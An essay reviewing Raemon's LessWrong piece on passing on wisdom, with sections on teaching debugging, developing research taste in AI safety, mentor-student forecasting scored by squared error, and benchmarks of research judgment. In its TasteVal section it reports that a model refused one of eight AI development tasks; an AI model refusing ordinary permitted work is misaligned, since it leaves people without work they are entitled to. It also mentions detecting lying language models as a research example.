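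By the end of the exchange Raemon was defending a much narrower claim. You can deliberately find out why someone else changed their mind, learn what you would do differently if you made the same change, and ask whether the change makes sense. Imagining the experiences that led to it may also help. Raemon would be extremely surprised if this didn't help at all, but not too surprised if it never worked as well as actually burning out or playing 200 hours of chess. PoignardAzur wouldn't be very surprised if it didn't help.

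The experiments on advice support Raemon on this narrow point, since Yaniv's students became more accurate even though they gave other people's answers little weight. It's plausible that listening helps as much with a frightening lesson, but that is still a guess. Even if it does, that falls well short of Raemon's original hope that humanity might one day pass on wisdom at scale.

### A feeling from tournament chess

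Another commenter, Niggling, doubted that words alone could convey certain feelings, such as one that comes from getting good at chess. In Niggling's example, a player rated about 1500 to 1800 can beat or draw with everyone in an average high school, but then loses badly at a tournament. The player now finds beginners' puzzles easy and grandmasters' puzzles absurdly difficult. Through hundreds of hours of study, the player learns how far effort can take someone, but then has to play a ten-year-old prodigy.

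Such a player is confident of beating nearly any stranger, knows they are nowhere near the top, and feels compassion for people with less talent. Niggling couldn't see how to add this combination to someone's experience library unless they had already done extremely well at a similar game.

Raemon replied that a person with a good imagination could probably work it out from other experiences, such as a different kind of confidence and a different harsh lesson from reality. He then asked what someone with this combination of feelings would correctly do differently. If they would better estimate how long it takes to master something, a table of ratings and hours of practice might be enough without the feeling, but if they would be kinder to people who learn slowly, the feeling may be essential. Raemon and Wang had never got to this question themselves, on nearly the same subject, so the lack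 of a ready answer doesn't weaken Niggling's position.

Niggling's comment is a fair attempt at what Niggling calls impossible. Someone who has never played in a tournament can learn from it that there are levels above the one where they seem unbeatable, and get some idea of how it feels to find out. Only a reader who later entered a tournament could say how much of the experience the comment had left out.

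### Readers' verdicts and the debugging test

LessWrong's staff curated the essay, selecting it for special promotion. The curator had hesitated because Raemon is a colleague, and warned that the essay was long and sometimes lost its pace. They advised readers to skip or skim when bored, but thought the essay had some success in communicating a whole worldview. LessWrong's *Tacit Knowledge* page lists it with 155 points from 59 votes, compared with 288 from 161 for Sabien's *Sazen*. The site's *Wisdom* page lists it with 167 points.

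"Subskills of Listening to Wisdom" does not appear to have been among the 50 winners when LessWrong users voted on the best posts of 2024. Another of Raemon's essays did win, and that one at least gave readers a definite result. It describes a planning exercise in which participants kept saying that a puzzle was impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They gave the assumption a probability of about 70% and were wrong every time.

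Votes show what readers liked, but a report from someone who used the method is more informative. Hugo L, who rated the essay highly, recalled that before they began to consider a learner's stage, some of their attempts to pass on knowledge had succeeded and others had floundered because they included too much information. This is one person's recollection, but it comes from someone other than Raemon.

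Raemon told PoignardAzur that he was most focused on testing his ideas by teaching junior programmers debugging and "code taste", though he didn't think the results should persuade a sceptic. Debugging is a clearer test than his conversation about chess in one respect, because a teacher can see whether a student finds the fault. But debugging is mostly ordinary tacit knowledge. Students seldom have to give up a load-bearing belief to learn to find faults faster, so even a very good result would be little evidence about burnout.

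Raemon's essay *Debugging for Mid Coders* gives an example of what he wants to teach. He and a junior developer were tracing an error backwards through LessWrong's code when both sensed that going further was pointless. Raemon asked himself how they had known, and decided it was because they had reached the edge of a feature they had just built. The code beyond it was older and had been working, and they hadn't touched it. Explaining the hunch gave him advice that a beginner can use, which is to notice which parts of a program belong together and ask which of them could plausibly contain the fault.

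Where he can't explain how a good developer narrows down the possibilities, he offers a mechanical method instead. The programmer checks the code halfway between the last point where everything works and the point where the error appears, then repeats this on the half that must contain the fault. This takes about six or seven checks for 100 lines of code.

Experts in the comments had trouble explaining some of what they do. A programmer with about 25 years of experience described noticing an important message in a log that was scrolling past at half a page per second. When someone asked whether they read all the text on the screen, the programmer said the process was subconscious and hard to describe.

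## Passing on research judgment in AI safety

*Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"* does not give a method for passing on research judgment, the ability to tell, before seeing results, which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Its links to AI safety come from Raemon's other work and from the comments.

Earlier in 2024, Raemon had spent six weeks working out how to train people to think better about hard problems. In *Rationality Research Report*, he says he wants people to spend more and better hours thinking about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), especially from AI. Some problems may need one person to combine ten or more years of experience, in which case hiring more researchers doesn't help. Mentors could help people learn faster, but he thinks there are too few. His main idea was to teach people to make plans ten times as good as their current ones, as part of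 an "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act).

Raemon also wondered whether "research taste", or research judgment, could carry over between fields. MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors, can give someone taste in one branch of the subject. But researchers disagree about which branches matter, and a newcomer has to choose one first. He imagined experts from several established fields writing up real situations, so that learners could guess what the expert would do and then study their own mistakes. He admitted that this would take a very long time and might not work.

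A commenter doubted that the ability to break skills into parts would carry over much between fields, because they thought about 95% of the work depends on knowing the particular field. If so, general principles might save people from bad mistakes without making the best researchers any better. Raemon agreed that science usually works this way, but he didn't think ordinary science would solve the problems he cares about in time. That urgency is a reason to want a general skill, but it isn't evidence that one exists. If the commenter is right, people have to learn judgment from others in the same field, which makes listening to them more important.

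### Tools, curiosity and persuasion

George Wang, Raemon's partner in the two-hour trial, compared researchers to someone who wins every fight with a sucker punch. That person may just work on their sucker punch until they visit a martial arts gym and lose badly. Researchers have no equivalent gym where they could find out how much better they might be. Wang suspects that many of them master a few tools and then pick problems those tools can solve, leaving more important problems untouched.

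Raemon has a similar impression of some senior researchers. He thinks they don't consistently steer towards the hardest and most uncertain part of a problem, where they would find out soonest if an idea is wrong. He and Wang offer only impressions. Being good with a tool is often a sensible reason to choose a problem, but it's a bad one when nobody asks whether the problem matters.

Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, had spent nearly two years on a theory of how misaligned goals form inside a system, and asked whether to practise deliberately or follow his curiosity. Raemon had discussed much the same choice under his training report. He thinks excitement is an important source of motivation and isn't sure how to interfere with it without doing damage. He guesses that researchers could work in areas where the interesting problems are also important, then choose among those problems by excitement.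 Someone still has to judge which areas those are, and staying curious about a theory for two years can't show whether it is any good.

Raemon also pointed to LessWrong writer TsviBT on the empathy needed to talk with people who work on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Someone whose income, friends and sense of purpose come from that work may well have load-bearing beliefs about how safe it is. But a safety researcher may depend just as heavily on believing the work is dangerous. Sandboxing would help both of them if each is willing to conclude that the other is right.

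### Why judgment is slow to learn

An experiment can produce results within days, but it may take months to find out whether the idea behind it was good. A student who finishes two projects a year has seen only ten outcomes after five years.

Those outcomes are also hard to interpret. A project may fail because the idea was bad, the code had a bug, or the student stopped a month too early. An apparent success may be an error nobody has caught. Neel Nanda, who mentors researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks, warns in *My Research Process* that too little scepticism "just feels like doing research". As Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) describe in *TASTE*, much safety research concerns the risks of future AI systems, so nobody can yet check the answer.

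An apprentice learns by copying, and can copy a mentor's mistakes as easily as their insights. Several students of one respected mentor may pick up the same mistake and then find their agreement reassuring.

### What researchers advise

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended exercises for developing research judgment years before Raemon's essay. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he separates taste, which is picking good problems and good ways to attack them, from technique, such as programming and training models. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop. The exercise he considers most useful is to list research ideas and have a mentor rate them. This takes an afternoon, while trying every idea could take years.

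In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with data. A mentor is a quick source of data. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student should predict the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. When the prediction is wrong, the student finds out what the mentor knew or noticed. Nanda also recommends paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning and asking what is missing, which he calls one of his most effective ways of learning from people. This is very close to Raemon's interviewing step, which also aims to teach the student the reasons behind a verdict.

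Nanda and Raemon differ over how much experience a conversation can replace. Raemon hopes that one very good conversation can replace much of it. Nanda thinks judgment develops from a great many examples, most of them from doing research, and that each conversation adds one more. He advises beginners to start with projects that give quick feedback, to keep a log of predictions and to expect skill at choosing problems to come last. He also says he often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas and engage badly with criticism, and that it helps them a lot when some of those ideas fail. Letting ideas fail, like PoignardAzur's way of teaching through failure, suits a two-week project better than a two-year research programme.

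A study by Baig and colleagues provides some evidence on how conversation affects research judgment. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience through MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. The researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

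Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. The preferences matched 53% of the time before the discussion, hardly better than chance, and 49% of the time after it. Agreement rose only for preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. So talking to a colleague did not generally bring these researchers closer to what other experts thought.

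Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can settle these quickly. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Asking what experience lies behind a view should help most with the differing expectations. These researchers had little time to ask. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. They were also peers, so the study can't show how much a student learns from a mentor.

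### Comparing forecasts

A mentor and a student can learn more by writing down what they expect. Suppose the student wants to build a detector that spots when a language model is lying, and the mentor thinks the project will stall. When the student asks what experience this is based on, the mentor describes seeing two such detectors do well on the examples their builders had collected and then fail on everyone else's. When the student asks what the mentor would do differently, the mentor says they would spend the first week testing the detector on someone else's examples and stop if the results were poor.

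The student still disagrees. The two agree on what would count as success, say a detector that works on new examples within four months, and each privately writes down its probability. The mentor writes 0.2 and the student 0.7. The student already learns something from the mentor's number, because "it will probably stall" could have meant anything from 0.05 to 0.45.

They score each forecast by its squared error:

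squared error = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. If the project fails, the mentor scores 0.2², or 0.04, and the student scores 0.7², or 0.49. If it succeeds, the mentor scores 0.64 and the student 0.09.

One failure proves little, because a project with a 70% chance of success still fails 30% of the time. The mentor's estimate implied an 80% chance of failure and the student's 30%, so the failure was about 2.7 times as likely if the mentor was right. Someone who had trusted the two estimates equally should now think the mentor's has about a 73% chance of being right. That is enough reason to listen more carefully to the mentor next time, but hardly enough to defer.

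Suppose they make the same two forecasts for 20 similar projects. If 4 succeed, the mentor's average error is 0.16 and the student's is 0.41. If 14 succeed, the mentor's is 0.46 and the student's is 0.21. They tie if 9 succeed. If one of them has the true probability and the projects don't affect one another, the other will have the lower error in fewer than 1 in 100 such sets of 20. Smaller disagreements are much harder to settle. If the forecasts were 0.4 and 0.5, the person with the wrong one would still have the lower error about a quarter of the time.

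At four months each, 20 projects in a row would take nearly seven years. The pair could collect outcomes faster by also forecasting other people's projects or the results of single experiments, though skill at predicting next week's result may not extend to choosing a research programme. They also need outcomes for the projects the mentor advises against, because if the student drops every one of those, nobody learns whether the mentor was right.

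The student could keep a separate record of how well they guess the mentor's number. Olah's and Nanda's exercises mostly train this ability, which is useful when the mentor is good. But a student who guesses 0.2 every time could match the mentor perfectly and still be badly wrong if 14 of the 20 projects succeed. *TASTE* has the same limitation because its answer key is researchers' preferences. The best AI model matched that key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers, but no one carried out the proposals to see which were better.

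### Measuring the choice of experiments

People now have something like the gym that Wang said was missing, though only for one part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and AI models choose experiments for a given problem. Its eight open-ended tasks are in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI programmer writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Everyone gets the same AI programmer, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for good judgment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, or after 120 hours in all.

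Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. The strongest of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of those best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused one, and results varied widely across tasks.

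*TasteVal*'s tasks have clear scores and fast feedback, which safety research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. *TasteVal* also doesn't test the choice of problem, so a researcher could do very well on all eight tasks and still work on problems that don't matter. *TastyBench* (2025) calls choosing problems strategic taste and designing experiments tactical taste. Wang's complaint was about strategic taste.

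In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the choice of problem. They gave AI models the research literature up to 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, this again measures agreement with the field, which can spend a year on the wrong problems.

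*TasteVal* may be most useful to a mentor for the good habits it identifies. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while the model bundled several training runs together and seldom abandoned an idea midway. A mentor can explain the first of these habits in a sentence and see within a week whether the student has adopted it.
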